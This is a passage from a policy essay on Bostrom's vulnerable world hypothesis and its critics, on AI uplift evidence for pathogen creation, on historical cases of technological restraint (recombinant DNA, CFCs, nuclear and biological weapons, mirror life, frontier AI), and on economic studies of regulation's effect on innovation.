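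The last kind, *Type-0*, is an accident. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons, because they had overlooked how much one form of lithium would contribute. Manhattan Project scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

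Type-2a and Type-2b vulnerabilities are collective-action problems, so the penalties, inspections and payments that can change a prisoner's dilemma could help with them. Type-0 is not a collective-action problem, because Bostrom stipulates that the people responsible would have gone ahead even if they had been perfectly coordinated, so they need better information. Type-1 attackers do not face a collective-action problem either, since they want the destruction, and a fine would not stop them. But governments face a collective-action problem over policing, because an attack prepared in a country with lax policing could kill people everywhere.

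### The argument and its critics

Bostrom's reasoning has three premises:

1. A black ball exists.
2. If progress continues, people will reach it.
3. Present institutions could not contain it.

If all three are true, continued progress under present institutions will very probably lead to devastation. Bostrom calls the hypothesis "an open question", but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. A critic therefore has to do more than point out that the hypothesis is unproven.

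The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about an early version of the paper, he writes that he has not seen data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that AK-47 rifles and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and that heavier weapons need large support teams.

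This is good evidence against a gradual trend, but a black ball could appear without one. A chart of explosives in 1933 would not have predicted a bomb more than a thousand times as powerful as any before it. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and said, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Other critics complain that nobody can test the hypothesis. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, statistics cannot settle it until people draw a black ball or empty the urn. Nielsen agrees that it is not testable in the usual sense, because it covers every technology anyone might ever invent, but he thinks new knowledge can make it more or less plausible. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which a black ball is extremely unlikely to appear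 even if policing and governance never improve. He says that many technology enthusiasts take this for granted, but that it is not at all obvious.

The good record so far shows that black balls are not common, but it is only weak evidence against a rare one. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so despite the planet's perfect safety record until then, a chemist who learned how to start one fire might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations.

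Ćirković disputes premise 2 in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, arguing that invention is not a random draw. He calls the phrase "technological development continues" ambiguous and says people should direct development instead of waiting for threats to appear. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would mark the dangerous ones before anyone reached them. By analogy, a good mechanic can find a fault in a car with tens of thousands of parts because he knows roughly how they fit together. Ćirković accepts that critics may find the task too complex, but replies that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them.

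A rough map of dangerous technologies seems possible. Bostrom suggests that there might be hints of how dangerous a technology is before it is invented, and he already advises against working on bioweapons or on using lasers to enrich uranium. But nobody has experience of civilisations breaking down that compares with a mechanic's experience of cars. A detailed map could also guide attackers, and Szilard faced the same dilemma.

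Ćirković also points out that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed size, and argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies enlarge it by radicalising people. Opposing totalitarianism is worthwhile anyway, but it would do little to reduce the Type-1 risk. Cutting the number of potential attackers from 800 to 400 makes a difference only if a weapon needs more than 400 users to devastate civilisation. Bostrom estimates that halving the number would reduce the Type-1 risk by 5 or 10%.

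Premise 3 may be false if defences improve as fast as attacks. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that almost every black ball probably has an antidote, such as a cheap vaccine against an engineered virus, and that faster progress brings the antidote sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a similar case for faster growth.

Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable. But faster invention barely shortens the wait if most of it is spent making and delivering billions of doses, and it cannot help if the first use is fatal. A burst of invention could also open several vulnerabilities at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that an AI-driven burst would increase the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, even though new technology would also provide protection.

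The balance between attack and defense differs by technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a review of military cases by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that the balance varies greatly and that missiles are likely to favor the attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that biology also favors the attacker, because cures take a long time to develop while the pathogen multiplies. Defenders have a better chance in computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that an AI that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for a defender, who may be able to fix it first.

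### AI and the making of pathogens

Nobody is known to have a Type-1 weapon today. Biology is the most likely source of one, and the main protection is that few people have the skill to make it. If one person in 1,000 could make a dangerous pathogen, and skill were unrelated to motive, then on average 0.8 of the 800 willing attackers would be able to make one. If AI raised the proportion to one in 100, the average would be eight.

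AI models already have much of the knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one that did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading AI agents matched or beat experts at tasks that combine biology and programming, and one model wrote a program that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison.

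AI has helped less with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting, without a teacher, tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with access to AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet, though the AI users got further through the intermediate steps. The study's best estimate is that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data are compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to a 2.6-fold improvement. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

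The trial is reassuring about mid-2025 AI, but less so about novices, since about 6% of them succeeded in eight weeks. The novices had a fully equipped laboratory and worked with a harmless virus, so an attacker would face more obstacles. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that security experts risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience as a safeguard. They base this on their own years of laboratory work rather than on an experiment.

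Models have also improved since the trial. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that current models can accurately guide a user through making live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Polio itself is a poor candidate for a black ball because most people are vaccinated. As Nielsen notes, how dangerous a pathogen is depends partly on people's immunity to it.

Evidence of actual misuse points more to governments than to lone attackers. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. The company said the cases did not show an imminent threat, but did show significant research linked to "state actors of concern". Governments can usually be deterred, so this is weak evidence about Type-1. In a survey they also describe,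 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Type-1 capabilities are probably closer than they were in 2019 because expert knowledge has become much easier to get, though a lack of laboratory skill and materials still stops most people.

### If the chance is one in ten

If the hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, supporters of unrestrained progress would have to accept roughly a 10% chance of at least 1.2 billion deaths, or at least 120 million expected deaths, to avoid slowing even one technology. Progress may well save far more than 120 million lives, but selective restraint would keep nearly all of that progress.

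A 10% chance that some future invention is a black ball implies a much smaller chance for any particular invention. If people will make another million inventions, of which at most one is a black ball, the average invention has a one in ten million chance of being it. If warning signs pick out 1,000 of the million, and these would include a black ball nine times out of ten, each of the 1,000 has about a one in 11,000 chance of being the black ball. Assuming a black ball would kill 1.2 billion people, that is 108,000 expected deaths for each of the 1,000 inventions and about 12 for each of the others.

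Delaying a useful medicine could easily cause more than 12 deaths, so the 999,000 inventions without warning signs should be left unrestricted. Restricting the other 1,000 could be worth a considerable sacrifice. With these numbers, selective restraint makes sense, but only because the warning signs are good. If the signs were no better than chance, each of the 1,000 would account for only 120 expected deaths, and restricting them might hold back an antidote.

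The result for innovation by default again depends on which of Thierer's tests its supporters apply. Waiting for actual harm can work for Type-2b, where damage usually builds slowly enough for people to respond. It fails for Type-0 and the worst Type-1 weapons, because the first harm could be the devastation itself. A chance of one in 11,000 is far from "highly probable", though it might meet the looser test of "concrete potential harm".

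Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to its probability. If the hypothesis is only 10% likely to be true, the dangers of such powers could outweigh that reason. Hanson warns that "bad cases make bad law", and that extreme but unlikely scenarios can also be used to argue for less government. Narrower restrictions are easier to justify, but the case for them assumes that they would keep the technology out of use.

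## Whether dangerous technologies can be held back

Restricting a dangerous technology achieves little if the technology arrives just as soon anyway. Many technologists believe it usually does, and Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give one of the fullest defences of this belief in *The future of AI is already written*. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can slow the stream with barriers but cannot keep it from reaching the bottom.

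### The case that restraint is futile

Barnett and colleagues start from inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. Even societies with no contact arrive at similar solutions. When the Spanish met the Aztecs in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separation, both had irrigation, currency and standing armies.

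Useful inventions also spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. A country that gives up a technology with large economic or military advantages falls behind those that adopt it. Barnett and colleagues conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when its advantages are quick and overwhelming.

The simultaneous inventions show that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention, but not that a rule binding every inventor would fail, because nobody was trying to stop Hall, Héroult or Bell. The smuggled machinery is better evidence that restrictions fail, since Britain did try to stop its spread, but by then the machines already existed and were making their owners rich. Whether abstaining puts someone at a disadvantage also depends on what competitors do and how bad the danger is, as the difference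 between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game shows.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, states a more careful version, the *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom says this could be false if some such capability is too difficult ever to reach, or if people could develop the only technology that provides it but never do.

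The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular inventions. People can still refrigerate food without CFCs, so the end of CFCs is no evidence against it. It also has no deadline, so no record of restraint, however long, could refute it. Bostrom leaves open the order in which capabilities arrive and whether anyone uses them.

### Arrival, timing and form

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that it will arrive eventually, that its arrival date is fixed, or that its form and use are fixed. The conjecture supports only eventual arrival. Barnett and colleagues go further and expect roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, but they concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible".

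A ban that eventually fails can still help if it lasts until there is a defence against the technology. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody breaks a ban, it has a 98% chance of failing within 200 years but a 55% chance of lasting at least 30. If the technology would otherwise arrive in 10 years and a defence against it in 25, a ban that lasts 30 years prevents a 15-year period without protection. Bostrom similarly argues that even if every possible technology is bound to arrive, it matters which comes first.

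History gives little support to the idea that technologies arrive on fixed dates. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes longer delays. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

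AI has moved faster than weaving did. Barnett and colleagues estimate from chip sales that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Thousands of well-funded people are looking for the next step in AI, so they probably overlook less than people in weaving did.

The evidence is mixed on whether technologies could have taken different forms. *Are technologies inevitable* points out that inventors can combine existing technologies in an enormous number of ways, that they explore these haphazardly, and that whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it. But if only a few combinations are useful, inventors may arrive at the same ones by different routes. The use of technologies varies more clearly. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Italy closed its last one in 1990, although both countries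 could draw on the same physics.

### Scientists who stopped themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one species into another, and some feared that an altered gut bacterium might spread cancer genes or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The request had no legal force, but there were no known violations.

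In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria, and a few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

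The pause shows that competing scientists can stop without the threat of punishment, at least when they expect to start again soon. It is not evidence that restraint prevented a disaster, because the danger turned out to be small.

A ban on editing human embryos that will grow into children has lasted longer. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited it and none that explicitly allowed it. The best-known violation came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

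Grace counts human genetic modification among the technologies that countries barely pursue even though it could make them more competitive. Barnett and colleagues argue that the advantages of human cloning would take decades to appear, so one generation of restraint proves little, and this is a reasonable answer to Grace's example too. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can also screen their embryos instead of editing them. Commercial interest is growing, however, and in 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced about $30 million in funding for research on embryo editing.

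The ban did not stop He Jiankui, but his punishment and disgrace probably discouraged imitators. Discouraging imitators is useful when a violation harms a few people, but it would not help with *mirror life*, where a single violation might cause a catastrophe.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things consistently use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the reversed molecules. In December 2024 an international group of scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating such organisms, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and spread through people, animals and crops. Antibiotics might not work on the bacteria, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not recognise them.

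The warning seems to have worked so far. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that the EU, the United States and China have funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, but that no group is known to be building a mirror organism now. Several American funders have said they will not pay for such work, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, mention laboratories that have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell.

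Scientists have given up little by not creating mirror life. NTI's *Risky Business* notes that it has no practical benefit. Mirror-image proteins could make good drugs because they last longer in the body, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Nobody can build a mirror bacterium today, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it will take 10 to 30 years. The scientists who warned about mirror life estimated that building one within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which lasted about 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

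Restraint will become harder as the cost falls. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that laboratories have already made enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and that further progress could allow a wider range of people to attempt a whole organism. The board wants governments to agree on "red lines" well before then, but it is hard to decide where to put them. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists would prohibit mirror ribosomes, the part of a mirror cell that would build its proteins. This would be safer than prohibiting only living mirror cells, which would allow every step but the last. However, it might also rule out an efficient way to make mirror-image drugs, whereas a ban on living cells alone would have almost no effect on medicine.

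In their strategy paper, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue that governments cannot wait for warning signs before acting on mirror life, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. The materials are available worldwide, so they recommend openness and early cooperation with China. They also want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. That promise makes sense only if a mirror organism is useless as a weapon. A country that feared its rival's nuclear programme would be much less willing to make a similar promise about nuclear weapons.

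### Treaties on chemicals, bombs and germs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments banned CFCs in rich countries from 1996 and in poorer ones from 2010. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Emissions of one CFC began to rise again after 2012, but scientists measured the increase in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China. By 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

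Substitutes made the ban affordable, which fits Barnett and colleagues' argument that a technology is easy to constrain when something else works about as well for nearly the same price. The prospect of regulation helped to produce those substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for them around 1980, when further rules seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when rules seemed likely again.

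Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and Barnett and colleagues cite them as the true test of whether humanity can control technology. Restraint did not prevent their development. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb only four years after the United States, and Bostrom notes that without its spies it would have needed just another year or two.

Restraint did much better against the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and says that most were abandoned. South Africa even dismantled six finished bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets inspectors check civilian nuclear plants, and American promises of protection gave allies such as West Germany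 and South Korea less reason to build their own weapons. The countries that did have the bomb still built large arsenals, which held about 70,000 warheads in total at the peak of the Cold War.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing or possessing germ weapons but provides no inspectors. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and used the new genetic engineering methods that Berg and his colleagues had worried about. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

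The two treaties differ mainly in what inspectors could look for. Enriching uranium takes a large plant with few other uses, but a factory that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines.

### What went with success

The six cases suggest five conditions that make restraint easier. The judgements in this table are rough. "Substitutes" includes other ways of meeting the same need, such as a country relying on an ally's protection instead of building its own nuclear weapons.

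| | Few actors | Visible inputs | Substitutes | Low military value | Shared view of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | No | Partly | Seemed so | Mostly | Pause held |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | No | No | For nuclear powers | Partly | Yes | One huge violation |
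| Heritable gene editing | No | No | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | One known offender |
| Mirror life | So far | Partly | Yes | Probably | Mostly | No known attempt |

CFCs met all five conditions, and their phase-out came closest to complete success. Every case had at least a partly shared view of the harm, but the Soviet programme shows that this is not enough. Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. Restraint on gene editing, for example, has mostly held even though its inputs are not visible, because edited babies have little military use. Visible inputs seem to matter much more for weapons.

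Six famous cases cannot show how much each condition matters. The restrictions may also seem more successful than they were, because successful cheating stays hidden. In 1978, this table would probably have listed the ban on biological weapons as a success, because the cheating had not yet been exposed.

### How common restraint is

Grace argues that people underestimate restraint because they think of technology as a path the world has to follow, when the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many of those it neglects are worthless, but Grace lists valuable ones that safety or ethical concerns have slowed. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

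AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines geoengineering, which could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. Opponents say nobody has shown it to be safe, but this is partly because they have blocked experiments that could test its safety.

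Maas has compiled about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint and thinks the true number is higher. Weapons that countries built are better remembered than those they did not, such as a bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when its developers gave it up for other reasons.

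The lists are biased too, because their compilers were looking for restraint. A list that leaves out failed attempts can show that restraint happens, but not how often it works. Some of the technologies may also have been dropped because they disappointed their makers. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but electric cars also had short ranges and took a long time to charge. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* therefore has a narrower category for cases where concern about harm to others, or about another drawback that the decision-maker would not soon face, overcame the incentive to go ahead.

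Even in those cases, it can be unclear who was tempted. Replacing coal with nuclear power would save lives, but the nuclear plant's owner could not charge the people whose lives it saved. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. By contrast, an AI company that holds back a profitable model gives up money it would have kept.

So Grace and Maas have good evidence against the claim that people always develop valuable technologies promptly. Their cases are much weaker evidence about technologies expected to bring their owners quick profits or military power, which are the ones Barnett and colleagues have in mind.

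### Frontier AI by the same conditions

Only a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can train the most capable AI models. But others follow closely, and the models that Chinese developers release for anyone to download are only months behind the best American ones. Limiting only the leaders might therefore delay progress by little more than those months. The delay could be somewhat longer if the followers rely on copying the leaders, because they would then slow down too.

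The inputs to advanced AI are unusually visible. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best AI chips. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. In these respects AI resembles nuclear weapons more than it resembles the biological cases.

But this advantage shrinks over time. A bomb still takes kilograms of uranium or plutonium, as it did in 1945, while researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,600 in four years. Smugglers also get chips past controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI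 chips into China in 2024. Inspectors who find a data centre still have to work out what it is being used for, and AI Impacts points out that training an AI and updating a search engine may be hard to tell apart.

A trained AI model is a file that people can copy. The closest precedent is strong encryption, which the United States classified as a munition and tried to restrict in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues note that the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Controls on training are therefore more likely to work than attempts to recall a released model.

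General AI models have few substitutes. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI tools that assist workers cannot compete in the long run with systems that replace them. They compare a cleaner who has a better vacuum with a thousand robots that need no cleaner. The Cosmos Institute replies that people have steered technology before, and calls for an "AI equivalent of renewable energy" that keeps humans in charge. Narrower systems are already good enough for some purposes, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but nobody has yet built narrow systems that could replace a general model across the economy.

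AI has high military value, which puts it with nuclear weapons among the technologies that are hardest to hold back. It is also profitable long before it becomes dangerous. Maas observes that developers have more easily abandoned technologies that needed many years of work and offered no profitable uses along the way. Mirror life largely fits that description, but AI companies can sell every new model.

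People disagree about the harm AI could do. The heads of several leading AI companies have endorsed a slower pace, while other technology leaders reject the reasons for it. Agreement on CFCs became much easier after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985. An AI accident could also make agreement easier, but it might not lead to well-aimed rules. AI Impacts notes that much of the public took the Chernobyl disaster as a reason to abolish nuclear power instead of designing safer reactors.

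How effective restraint must be depends on the danger. Twice as many nuclear power stations carry roughly twice the risk, so a rule that prevents half of them is about half as good as one that prevents them all. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI might endanger the whole world. If so, it would not be enough to limit the number of developers to nine, the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The main benefit of restraint would then be the extra time before the first developer succeeded.

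## What regulation does to innovation: the evidence

A restriction that keeps a dangerous technology out of use can still do more harm than good if it also holds back useful ones. Economists have studied this side effect mainly for everyday rules about labour, privacy, pollution and medical safety. Their results often seem to conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

Suppose a government bans a poisonous solvent, and a paint company moves four of its ten chemists to finding a replacement. The *amount* of innovation may stay the same, since all ten chemists are still inventing, but its *direction* shifts from colours to solvents. The effect on *welfare*, meaning how well off people are overall, depends on whether cleaner air is worth more than the missing colours and any rise in the price of paint. A study of all the company's patents might find no effect, and a study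 of only its patents on safer solvents might find a large increase, but neither would show whether the ban was a good idea.

### French firms with 49 employees

Comparing countries reveals little about the effects of regulation, because heavily regulated countries differ from others in many other ways. French labour law allows a better comparison. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and deal with a union representative, among other duties. A firm with 49 employees therefore has less reason to grow, or to invent something that would make it grow.

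Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms with new patents drops sharply just below 50 employees. Unambitious firms might choose to stay that size, so they also studied how firms responded to growth in export demand, which was outside the firms' control. Firms generally patented more when demand grew, but the increase was much smaller among those with just under 50 employees.

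They estimated the effect on the whole economy with a model in which the rules act as a tax on profits. The data imply a tax of about 2.6%, which reduces innovation by 5.7% and cuts yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. After 50 years, people would be about 5% poorer than without the rules. In the model, the welfare loss is at least 2.2% of consumption.

Most of the missing patents are for small improvements. Among the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most, Aghion and colleagues found hardly any drop below the threshold, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross it anyway prefers to do so with a big invention. The rules also favoured inventions that save labour. However, in a 2014 study of multinational companies' subsidiaries in different countries, Rachel Griffith and Gareth Macartney found that strict job protection reduced radical innovation but did not affect small improvements.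 The effect of regulation on the kind of innovation is therefore less certain than its effect on the amount.

The welfare estimate includes only the costs of the rules and leaves out whatever workers gain from a safety committee or a say in how the firm is run, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge. The study is still good evidence that a rule can discourage inventions it was not meant to affect. A law that applied only to AI models above a certain size might similarly encourage developers to keep their models just below that size.

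### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits what companies can do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of their yearly revenue. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. Using a model of the app market, the economists estimated that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32%.

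Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had been removing apps from its store at the time. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps that did not meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The number of apps began to fall in March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no comparable drop.

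This objection is strong against the claim about disappearing apps but weaker against the claim about new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clear-out could not have had a direct effect. Something else that affected both stores, such as a crowded market, might still explain part of the fall. The law covers any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is based, so there was no obvious group of unaffected apps to compare with.

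A survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey shows that the law stopped some products, but it cannot confirm the figure of one third, because it missed developers who had gone out of business and counted developers instead of apps.

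The remaining apps also became less intrusive, partly continuing an earlier trend. This is the change in the direction of innovation that the law was meant to bring about.

### When fewer products leave people better off

Janßen and colleagues explain why losing a third of all apps might do little harm. The apps that leave mostly have few users, because making such apps comply is not worth the cost. Those users may also find a similar app.

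For example, suppose a store has 100 apps (all figures here are invented). Ten are hits with a million users each, and the other 90 have 1,000 users each. Every user gets $10 of value a year from an app. A privacy law drives out 33 of the small apps, and their 33,000 users switch to others that are worth $8 a year to them. They lose $2 each, or $66,000 a year in total. If all 10.09 million users value their extra privacy at 10 cents a year, the gain is about $1 million, so users as a group are better off even though a third of the apps are gone.

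The result can change if the law also discourages new apps. If developers could predict which apps would fail, the law would deter only those. Suppose instead that nobody can predict this, and that the law halves the number of new apps. In the long run, the store would have five hits instead of ten, and 45 small apps instead of 90. About five million people would use an app worth $8 to them instead of $10, for a total loss of $10.09 million a year. The law would then improve welfare only if users valued the extra privacy at more than $1 a year each.

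The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that success is hard to predict, and the law probably prevented some successful apps. The estimated 32% loss accounts for people switching to similar apps but not for the value of privacy, so the effect on welfare could be much better or even positive. Janßen and colleagues present this estimate as a loss that policymakers can weigh against other goals.

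### How much regulation added to the cost of nuclear power

Supporters of nuclear power often blame regulation for making it unaffordable. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the number of American regulatory guides on building reactors grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The changes often applied to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. A 1971 court ruling led to further requirements that affected 88 reactors.

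But nuclear plant costs were already rising by March 1968, when an official report cited in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* put the increase over the previous year at 15 to 20%. More expensive labour and materials accounted for about 6%, and higher interest rates and longer construction schedules also contributed.

According to Pielke, *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72% of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering. Regulation caused some of these indirect costs, for example when engineers had to redesign a pipe to meet a new rule. Poor planning caused others, such as the wages of supervisors waiting for late deliveries, so the 72% is not an estimate of what regulation cost. The study also found that the cost of the containment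 building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules were only part of the reason.

Other countries also had safety rules, but in many of them costs rose less than in the United States. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a 2016 study of seven countries by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, which found that costs fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly. This suggests that safety rules need not make reactors ever more expensive, although the American way of regulating might.

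Critics of the comparison objected that it used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. Suppose a plant needs $5 billion of labour and materials, spread evenly over the construction period, and the builder borrows at 10%. Interest adds about $1.4 billion if construction takes five years and $3.4 billion if it takes ten. A rule that doubled construction time from five years to ten would therefore add about $2 billion that the overnight cost leaves out.

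The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* complains that progressive supporters of nuclear power now argue that regulation has hardly raised its cost, while opponents argue that it has. The best evidence against the American rules concerns how often they changed. Engineers can design once for a strict rule that stays the same, but they may have to redo the work if a new rule is introduced during construction.

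A precise figure for the cost of regulation would not be enough to judge whether the rules were worthwhile. That also depends on any accidents they prevented and, if they led utilities to burn more coal, on the resulting deaths from air pollution.

### Whether rules can make firms more inventive

The business economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that environmental rules can benefit the companies that have to follow them. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) distinguishes three versions of this *Porter hypothesis*:

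- The *weak* version is that environmental rules can encourage firms to develop new products and processes.
- The *narrow* version is that they do so mainly when they work through the market, for example by taxing pollution instead of prescribing a particular filter.
- The *strong* version is that the resulting innovation can make firms or countries more competitive.

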